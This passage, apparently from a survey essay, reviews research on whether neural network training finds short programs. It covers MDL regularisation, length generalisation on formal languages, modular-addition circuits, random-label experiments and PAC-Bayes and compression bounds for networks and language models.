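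When weights can have many digits, a small weight can hold a lot of information. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, so weight decay penalises it less, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes many more bits to write down than 1/10. One alternative is to penalise the number of bits directly, as in the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which adds the length of the network's description to its total loss on the data, both measured in bits. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) trained small recurrent networks this way. The networks learned to add numbers and to recognise patterns such as a run of a's followed by equally many b's. They were simple enough for the researchers to prove several of them correct for inputs of any length.

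*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares a perfect, hand-built network for the a's and b's with networks trained by gradient descent. The training strings had at most 21 a's. The best trained network first failed at 73 a's, while the hand-built one was correct up to 1,500, the longest length tested. Some networks with weights near those of the hand-built network scored better than it did with a penalty on absolute or squared weights, or with no penalty, but the hand-built network was the optimum with the MDL penalty.

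Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six artificial languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started from perfect networks and used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. For a small fragment of English, MDL shortened the network from 870 to 414 bits, and its loss on new data was 2% above the theoretical minimum. The loss was 13% above the minimum with a penalty on absolute weights, 21% with a penalty on squared weights and 39% with no penalty.

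Much of this difference seems to come from letting the search add neurons. When only the weights could change, all the methods stayed within about 1.3% of the minimum on the three simplest languages. Still, when Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from perfect networks for those languages, with either of the usual penalties or none, the networks moved away from the perfect solution and did worse on new data. They couldn't use gradient descent with MDL, because the length of the fraction that encodes a weight jumps as the weight changes.

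Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a description length that changes smoothly. They replaced each weight with a probability distribution, which adds more to the description length the further it is from a prior that many weights share. The prior combines several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values add little, and an unused weight can keep the prior distribution and add nothing. They proved that, as the limits on time and memory rise, the smallest description length achievable with suitable transformers is at most a constant longer than with the shortest program.

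They then trained transformers to compute the parity of a whole string of bits and tested them on lengths not seen in training. For comparison, they started one run from weights they had compiled from a short program. All three networks fitted the training data perfectly.

| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits for the network | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
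| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The description-length objective strongly favours the short solution, which takes about 3,000 times fewer bits and is also the only one that works on new lengths. But training from random weights didn't find it. To find out why, Shaw and colleagues studied a small two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Training failed in the same way there, and the shared prior collapsed into a single bell curve, whereas the prior of a good hand-built solution had several narrow ones. They suspect this collapse is part of the problem and suggest looking for training methods that prevent it.

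## What do networks trained on algorithmic tasks actually learn?

If training finds a program for a task, the network should keep giving right answers on inputs much longer than any in the training data, whereas a network that has memorized answers or learned a rule that holds only within the training range should start to fail. The counting bound does not apply to these longer inputs, because they come from a different distribution than the training examples. Researchers therefore test networks on longer inputs, and for some small networks they also work out the algorithm from the weights.

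### Longer inputs than in training

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They sorted the tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them: a fixed number of states, a stack (where only the top item is accessible) or a tape. Some of their recurrent networks had a stack or a tape attached. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings had between 41 and 500. The table gives the average accuracy on the test strings, in per cent, for the best run of each architecture. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it keep information, and it can learn to count.

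| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reversing a string | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Repeating a string | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Sorting | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |

Guessing scores 50, or 20 on sorting. The recurrent networks mostly succeeded when they had the kind of memory the task required. All of them failed to multiply binary numbers, perhaps because the number of steps grows as the square of the numbers' length.

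Some of the successful networks had visibly learned a suitable procedure. The hidden states of a recurrent network trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last bit, although two would have been enough. On arithmetic with nested brackets, a network with a stack stored its intermediate result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed.

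The transformer did little better than guessing on parity, which needs only one bit of memory. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the signals that tell a transformer each symbol's position, because these take new values in strings longer than those in training. Another study from the same year suggests a further reason.

### Shallow shortcuts

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers with up to 16 layers to follow 19 automata through 100 symbols. For every automaton, including one that shuffles five objects, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same length. These networks can't have succeeded by storing the strings, because they trained on at most a million of at least 2^100 possible strings. They also have far fewer layers than the strings have symbols, so they don't simply process one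 symbol per layer. Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts, a term that also covers the tree and the zigzag formula for parity.

A transformer can take a shortcut to parity by counting the 1s with attention and using its feed-forward part to compute whether the count is odd. The feed-forward part then has to learn the right answer for each count, and it can learn only from counts that occur in training. A million random strings of 100 bits will usually include none with 75 or more 1s. As expected from this shortcut, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s without changing the length, and it fell most on rare counts. It also dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM stayed accurate under both changes.

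So a trained network can be part program and part table. Counting is an algorithm that works on an enormous number of strings, but the step after it is a table with about 75 useful entries. Liu and colleagues also steered transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate states and pay more attention to recent symbols. The networks then handled longer strings.

Transformers trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The evidence from some models fitted an algorithm that combines neighbouring shuffles in a tree. The evidence from others fitted a variant that also computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible results.

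### Watching an automaton form

A recurrent network trained on strings of up to ten bits is sometimes right about strings of 10,000 bits, even though training doesn't reward this. To find out why, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons to compute the parity of all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton from the network. Each distinct hidden state was a state of the automaton, with transitions to the hidden states the network entered after reading a 0 or a 1.

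The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, in effect a lookup table. States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the error then fell to zero at all tested lengths at once.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings leave the network in nearby hidden states and require the same outputs whatever comes next. If the output for one string is already right, moving the other string's state closer to the first improves its output. Gradient descent therefore often pulls the two states together. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and every pair agreed on all later outputs in the data. The explanation doesn't depend on noise or a penalty on the weights.

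The final automaton still had many more than two states. A standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state parity machine, but the procedure would do the same to any automaton that gives the right answer at every length. The merging during training is more informative, because it shows that training replaced a table with a loop, though one much larger than necessary.

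Merging requires enough data and small initial weights. Otherwise the network keeps its tree, fits the training strings perfectly and performs at chance on strings of 100 bits. The results were similar for tasks based on randomly generated automata. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, however, the attention patterns showed clear merging but the hidden states did not.

Gradient descent can learn parity here, even though ordinary networks fail to learn the parity of all bits at one fixed length. It probably succeeds because the training data includes strings of one and two bits and the network applies the same weights at every step, so it can learn from short strings the update it must apply to long ones.

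### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

Transformers tend to generalize to longer strings on tasks that can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. The amount of memory a task needs is a poor predictor of this generalization. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an efficient test for whether a C-RASP program can solve the same task as a given automaton. They trained transformers on 125 automaton tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the tasks with a C-RASP program and collapsed soon after length 50 on the others.

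A small change to a task can determine whether transformers generalize to longer strings. They can when valid strings consist of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not when the blocks are ab and aabb. C-RASP programs also can't compute parity, or store a bit that later symbols may overwrite, though both tasks need only one bit of memory. If transformers are biased toward short programs, those programs are in a language where counting takes few instructions and overwriting a bit takes many.

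Yang and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random starts to find successful runs and plotted the best one for each task. Their results therefore show what training can find, which may differ from what it usually finds.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested newer architectures on four ways of changing a variable. The networks, with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and were tested on sequences of up to 64,000.

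| Change | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | x stays 4 | fails on much longer sequences | perfect |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | fails on much longer sequences | perfect |
| Changed using its own value | x = x + 5 | fails on much longer sequences | perfect |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | incomplete even at training lengths | good up to about 2,500 changes |

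The swaps entry is for the better of two versions of Gated DeltaNet. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found a similar division with records of Python sessions that rearrange variables. Recurrent networks learned the task from occasional printouts of the variables, while transformers failed even with frequent ones.

The benchmark also included four commercial models from the autumn of 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well when variables were written once or overwritten. On the two harder kinds of change, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Any of these models could write a correct Python program for the task, so being able to write a program evidently doesn't mean a model can execute it reliably inside the network.

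### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what large transformers learned transferred to other kinds of sequence. On sources where the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, large LSTMs and transformers predicted as well as possible. So gradient descent can produce a fairly general predictor, at least when the preference for short programs comes from the training data.

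Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that ordinary training doesn't create a preference for short programs, because the loss has no term for program length. To illustrate this, they took 48 rules that each generate 128 bits and used several predictors to predict the next 64 bits from the first 16. Two of the predictors started with a list of 11,250 rules and averaged over the ones that matched the first 16 bits.

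| Predictor | Accuracy | Sequences recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |
| Average weighted towards short programs | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Unweighted average | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |

The comparison is weak evidence about transformers in general. This transformer started from random weights and trained only on the 16 revealed bits, whereas the averages were taken over a list that contained the right answer. Zenil and colleagues present the transformer as a controlled baseline, not as a stand-in for a large language model. The result also doesn't support Solomonoff's prior, because weighting towards short programs lowered the accuracy. The drop may partly reflect the choice of rules, which came in equal numbers from four families regardless of their length.

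They also tested 26 versions of openly available language models on sequences built from three digits, comparing them with a simple code that predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared so far. By the regret bound, a mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth loses at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the code. All 26 models exceeded this limit on their worst 24-digit sequences. The best model lost 4.5 bits more than the code, and the median model lost 36.5 bits more.

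This rules out only one kind of mixture. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/128 could lose 7 bits, and nobody has a reason to expect a weight of exactly one tenth in a language model. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at a roughly constant loss of 7 to 13 bits, while the losses of three others kept growing. The growing losses are stronger evidence against a mixture. Other measurements in the study depended on formatting. In one family of models, an apparent improvement with size largely disappeared when spaces separated the digits.

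### Modular addition on a circle

Tests of behaviour can show that a network has a general method without showing which one. The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that, on tasks like this one, a small transformer soon fitted all its training examples but did no better than chance on examples it had not trained on. Much later in training, its accuracy on those examples jumped to nearly 100%, which they called grokking.

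In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs computes the sum. Its algorithm has three stages.

First, the network places each number on several circles, one for each frequency k that it uses. On each circle, it stores the number a as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113.

Next, it adds the angles. Attention and the feed-forward part multiply the stored values and combine the products, using identities such as

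cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The result is the point on the circle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, so 113 and 0 share the same point and the network never has to divide.

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies k

Each cosine equals 1 for the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

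Several checks support this reading. The embedding weights concentrate on a few of the 56 possible frequencies, and most neurons closely follow a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the predictions got much worse. Removing the other 51 together made them slightly better, which is hard to explain if the network used a different method that only resembled this one.

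The circuit grew gradually, even though accuracy on new pairs jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked this growth by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and without them. The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular algorithm grew, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy rose.

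Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks didn't generalise. Once the training error is nearly zero, the loss barely differs between the two solutions, but weight decay still favours the one with smaller weights. Memorising the answers takes separate weights for each pair, while the circular algorithm reuses the same weights for every pair.

The learned circuit is fairly small but not minimal. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, which takes fewer than 200 AND, OR and NOT gates. The transformer's feed-forward part alone has 512 neurons, most of them in use. The network multiplies cosines, which suits its smooth units, much as counting suits attention.

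### Other ways to do the same sum

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that similar networks can use a different algorithm, called the pizza, which adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, so it still carries information about a + b. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. When the points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency is almost useless, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

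As a result, the pizza algorithm can be recognised by how the network's confidence varies with a − b. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by changing how much they relied on attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and others matched neither algorithm. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the two algorithms are versions of a single scheme that combines several rough remainders into one answer. Whether the networks learned one algorithm or several therefore depends partly on how finely one distinguishes algorithms.

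A convincing explanation of how a network works can easily be incomplete, as studies of networks that combine shuffles show. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that its algorithm sorts shuffles into subsets called cosets. Both groups supported their conclusions with experiments.

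In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it can be used to prove how accurate a network is with less work than trying every input. They couldn't derive a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Using their own explanation, which drew on both, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. Much of the behaviour of the other networks may still be unexplained.

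### Readable circuits in a language model

Modular addition networks are tiny and do only one task. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI looked for small circuits in transformers trained to predict Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

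One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies this information from the start of the string to the end. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far and comparing the result with a threshold.

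The researchers used this second circuit to predict a mistake. In a long list, the other symbols dilute the average, so the model's estimate of nesting depth should get worse, and it did. As with parity, reading the circuit revealed a real procedure and its weakness on long inputs.

The experiment shows that small circuits are enough to produce some of a language model's behaviour, but the researchers imposed the sparsity, so it doesn't show that ordinary training favours such circuits. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability.

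### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters and found neurons that respond to narrow patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No neuron is reliable alone, but the right answer usually gets the highest total score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the models mainly got worse at problems that fit that pattern.

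A year later, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out that its last digit was 5 because 6 and 9 add to 15. The model combined these results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which the researchers had not seen it use.

Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as the small transformers do on circles. Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics in one of these models, GPT-J. The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 repeats its response every ten numbers, so it can count as a narrow rule or as part of a rotation.

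A combination of two rules, one for a sum's size and one for its last digit, is a small program, while a thousand rules that each cover a few sums are closer to a lookup table. These studies don't establish where language models lie between the two, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The more recent results on tracking variables come from much stronger models and show the same kind of limit, with good performance up to a certain length and guessing beyond it.

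### The right picture with the wrong parts

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues raised a different doubt by comparing two sets of small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other set with SGD to draw the same pictures.

The Picbreeder network and the network trained with SGD produced practically identical pictures of a skull, but their internal representations differed. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another closed an eye, so the network had separate controls for meaningful parts. In the SGD network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network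 computes the same thing several times in unrelated ways, and entangled because unrelated things share the same weights.

This counts against the idea that SGD naturally finds programs made of reusable parts. But each network learned a single picture, so nothing in training favoured separating the mouth from the rest of the skull. Picbreeder's visitors had followed a long chain of different pictures, which may have favoured networks that were easy to vary. Training on many related examples could have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that their result extends to large models.

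### Good predictions from a wrong map

A network can also predict very well without learning the structure behind its data. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these answers implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles.

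Their test uses the same principle as merging states in a recurrent network. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations. The models often treated such routes as if they led to different places. Because of this fault, they frequently failed to find a way to the destination when the researchers forced occasional detours. A model trained on random drives coped better than one trained on the shortest routes, presumably because its training data included more unusual paths.

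In 2025 Vafa and co-authors ran a similar experiment on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. A short program accounts for all the data, but the network had apparently learned rules that worked well enough for the orbits it was trained on.

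Both results are consistent with the counting bound, but they conflict with a strong version of the program-search claim, that any network predicting rich data accurately must have found the program behind it.

### Unreadable or unstructured?

Furman, who credits the success of deep learning to program synthesis, argues that a network can have structure even when people find no algorithm inside it. Furman cites a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that some stopped only one of the games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong were responsible for that game, although they were ordinary parts of the chip's general logic. The methods failed to reveal how the chip worked, even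 though engineers had designed every part of it.

He is right that a failed attempt to read a network is weak evidence that it contains no algorithm. But if readable circuits support the hypothesis and unreadable ones never count against it, no inspection of a network could refute it. The reply also doesn't apply to the most serious contrary evidence, which is more than a failure to find an algorithm. The work on arithmetic found narrow rules at work, and the work on taxi routes found wrong answers about the map.

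Evidence against Furman could come from measuring how the number of neurons a network needs grows with its task. Going from two-digit to four-digit addition roughly doubles the size of a circuit for the schoolbook method, while the number of possible sums rises from 10,000 to 100 million. An experimenter could train networks on both ranges until they are equally accurate on new sums, then count the neurons each one needs. If the number roughly doubled, the network would be behaving like a program. If it grew a thousandfold, the network would be generalising with many local rules, and the same result on many other tasks would be strong evidence against program search. The experimenter would have to count neurons by removing them and measuring how much accuracy falls, so that the count doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret them.

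The choice of tasks also makes the evidence look more favourable than it is. Researchers study modular addition because it has a simple algorithm that they can recognise. When a short rule determines every label, a network that is right on all inputs must be computing that rule in some form. Nobody knows a short program for recognising a dog, so researchers can't check whether an image network has found one. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image network combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies into a car detector, but such examples are also limited to the ones researchers were able to interpret.

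Randomly generated tasks reduce this bias, because nobody picks them for a neat solution. Van Rossem and Saxe saw merging on random automata as well as on parity, which makes their account of recurrent networks more credible. Yang and colleagues generated many of their 125 languages at random, though they tuned the generator to cover different classes. Each of those languages has a finite automaton, but on many of them transformers failed to generalize to strings longer than those in training.

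## What would a theory of generalisation have to prove?

Training gives some networks a general procedure and others something closer to a lookup table, and a theory of generalisation would have to predict which. A 2016 experiment showed that many explanations popular at the time could not do this, even in principle.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the experiment on two standard collections of labelled photographs, and updated their account in 2021 in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and trained ordinary image networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted every random label on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. On ImageNet, one network reached 95.2% accuracy on 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks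 could also fit random labels on images of pure noise.

The same kind of network, trained on the true labels with every standard precaution against overfitting switched off, including weight decay, got 59.8% of new ImageNet photographs right. Guessing gets 0.1%. The precautions added about 18 percentage points, so they help, but they aren't the main reason the network generalises.

After training on random CIFAR-10 labels, a network makes no errors on its training images but misclassifies 90% of new ones. A generalisation bound that depends only on the architecture is the same whether the labels are random or true. To be valid for random labels, it must allow a 90% error rate on new images, so it must allow the same rate after training on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained network can change when one training example is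 replaced, has the same problem because it doesn't depend on the labels either.

They also proved that storing arbitrary labels takes few weights. For n inputs of d numbers each, a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights. The first d weights turn each input into a single number, which orders the inputs along a line. The n relu neurons switch on one after another along this line, each at its own threshold. One can then set the n output weights in turn, so that each corrects the output for the next input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to 103,072 weights.

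Someone who thinks training is a search for programs can still explain the experiment. The 1.2 million random labels contain about 12 million bits, and no short program prints them. A network that gets 95.2% of them right must hold about 11 million of those bits in its weights. An advocate can say that training found a table because nothing shorter existed, and that it found something shorter with the true labels. The runs with partly random labels fit this reading. The networks still matched every training label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, as one would expect from a rule plus a list of exceptions.

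SGD evidently doesn't search through programs in order of length, because training is too fast. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, whereas a search that tries short programs first, such as Levin search, would need around 2^11,000,000 steps to reach an 11-million-bit table of random labels. Since SGD can memorise such a large table this quickly, a theory has to explain why it doesn't simply memorise the labels when they are true.

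### Bounds for the network that training found

A useful bound has to depend on the solution as well as the architecture. The version of the counting bound that gives each function its own code length already does. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to continuous weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing any data, one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus some random noise. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

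kl(training error, true error) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

where m is the number of examples and both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q, P) measures how far Q is from P, in units of about 1.44 bits. On the left, kl is the same measure applied to two coins with the given error rates.

Suppose a network has a million weights and P is a bell curve of width 0.1 around each weight's random starting value. After training, 999,000 weights are still near their starting values and can vary as widely as P allows without harm. They add nothing to KL(Q, P). The other 1,000 have each moved by 0.2 and tolerate noise of only 0.01. Each adds

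ln(0.1/0.01) + (0.01² + 0.2²)/(2 × 0.1²) − ½ ≈ 3.81

so KL(Q, P) is about 3,810. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.064. If the noisy networks get 2% of the training examples wrong, their true error is at most 11.4%. Counting all the weights would again give no useful limit.

The formula also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that fits 60,000 random labels from ten categories has a true error of 90%, so KL(Q, P) must be at least about 138,000 for the inequality to hold. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this kind of bound to get the first non-vacuous results (guarantees better than guessing) for networks with many more weights than training examples.

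### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next word a probability close to zero, and the words in a document are not independent. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including one with nearly a billion weights. They capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, treated each document as one example, and restricted training so that a short code could describe the result, but the compressed models wrote poor text. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues treated each token, rather than each document, as an example. This allowed much milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-weight Llama 2.

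A rough calculation shows why counting tokens matters so much. For a compressed model of L bits, whose loss ranges over an interval of length R, the standard bound is

true loss ≤ training loss + R × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A model with 70 billion weights of 4 bits each has an L of 280 billion. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 10% uniform guessing mixed into the predictions, R is about 18.3 bits. If the training text has 2 trillion tokens, the last term is 4.0 bits per token. A training loss of 2.5 bits then gives a limit of 6.5 bits, compared with a loss of 15 bits for uniform guessing. If each document of 1,000 tokens counted as a single example instead, the term would be about 127 bits, too large for the limit to be useful.

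The token version covers only new continuations of contexts in the training text, not new documents. It also gives little support to the idea of a short program, since the description in this example is 280 billion bits long and the bound works only because the training text is even longer.

In 2025 Finzi and colleagues studied models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, which keeps the number of weights per token constant as models grow. Their bounds still improved with size, partly because larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are stored in fewer bits. Compressibility here follows a regular pattern that a theory of training could try to derive.

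### Why compressibility needs its own explanation

All these bounds take the length of the description as an input, which is measured after training a network and compressing it. If the description is short, the bound explains why the compressed network does well on new data, but not why training produced a compressible network. The guarantee would be the same whether the learner searched for short descriptions or found them by luck.

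The compressed network may also differ from the one that training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that this difference can matter a great deal. Uniform convergence requires training error and true error to be close for every classifier in some class at once. They kept only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all with true error below some small ε, and the bound on the gap between the two errors was still no better than 1 − ε.

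A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Each input consists of a signal of size 0.1, whose sign is the label, and 10,000 coordinates of random noise with a total squared length of 2. The classifier adds up 100 training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and labels a new input by the sign of its dot product with this sum. The signal contributes 100 × 0.1² = 1 towards the right answer, and the noise contributes about ±0.2, so errors on new inputs are extremely rare.

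Reversing the noise in every training input leaves the signal's contribution at 1 but makes each input's own noise contribute −2, so the classifier gets all 100 wrong. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed inputs are as typical a sample as the originals. So for almost any sample, the class contains an excellent classifier that gets every input in that sample wrong.

This failure depends on the two-sided form of uniform convergence, because it involves a classifier that does badly on a sample and well in general. A compression bound for classifiers that fit their data concerns the opposite case, where a classifier does well on the sample and might do badly in general. But it can't help here either, because the 10,000 noise coordinates in the sum have no short description. Deleting them gives a clean classifier that has a bound. The classifier that training produced has no useful bound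 of its own, although it is nearly as accurate. A network might similarly consist of a small program plus a large amount of harmless noise left over from its training data.

### When the number of examples depends on the program

Another group of theorems assumes that a small circuit or short program produced the labels, and puts an upper limit on how many examples a network of any size then needs.

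Wei, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, object to proofs that merely show that suitable weights exist. They require in addition that the network with the smallest loss on a limited number of examples be accurate on new ones. For a target with a circuit of s gates, they prove that a relu network reaches an error of at most ε with 99% probability from

(a power of s) × log(width × depth) / ε²

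examples, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. In a network of 20 layers, widening each layer from 1,000 neurons to a million multiplies this number by only about 1.7.

The proof depends on making the network robust. Wei and colleagues measure, for each input, the smallest change in the weights that would flip the answer. In a direct translation of a circuit, this margin can be tiny because small errors build up from layer to layer. For example, a chain might have 900 weights, all equal to 1, whose product has to stay above one half. Lowering each weight by 0.00077 halves the product, although the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is only 0.023. If the network rounds the value to 0 or 1 after every multiplication, some weight has to fall by at least a third before the answer can flip. Two relu neurons can do the rounding, which works because a circuit's intermediate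 values are bits.

The result for Turing machines uses a transformer that carries out one step at a time. The number of examples is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and log T, where T is the running time. For a run of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the running time contributes only a factor of a fixed power of 20. The number of examples is therefore much closer to program length than to circuit size, which grows at least in proportion to T if the circuit lays out the run step by step.

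Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, work with a small programming language that has loops, conditions, addition and comparison. They translate each program into a relu network, turning a loop into many copies of the same layers. They then describe networks in an alphabet that includes a symbol for "repeat this k times", so a loop stays short in the description. The learner outputs the network with the shortest description that fits all the data. If the target program has L statements and V variables, none of which ever exceeds B, this network's average error after n examples is at most

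C × L³ × V² × ln B / n

for some constant C. The proof is a counting argument over descriptions.

Their main example tests whether a number up to N is prime by multiplying all pairs of smaller numbers. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and B is N². For N = 1,000, each of two nested loops repeats about a million times, so the network has more than a trillion layers, but its description is still short.

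The guarantee needs a lot of data, however. Even if C were 1, the numerator for N = 10^12 would be about 6 million, so an error of 1% would take 600 million examples. For comparison, always answering "not prime" would give an error of about 3.8%, the share of numbers in that range that are prime. The counting bound applied directly to programs of 1,000 bits would need only about 70,000 examples. Much of the difference comes from describing every entry of every weight matrix, although most entries are zero. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that this part could be tightened.

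They also allow a fraction ρ of wrong labels. For each wrong label, a few extra layers can recognise that input and change the network's answer. With enough data, the shortest network that fits all the labels has an error of at most ρ times a factor that grows with ln N. This is a provable version of the rule plus exceptions suggested by the partly random labels.

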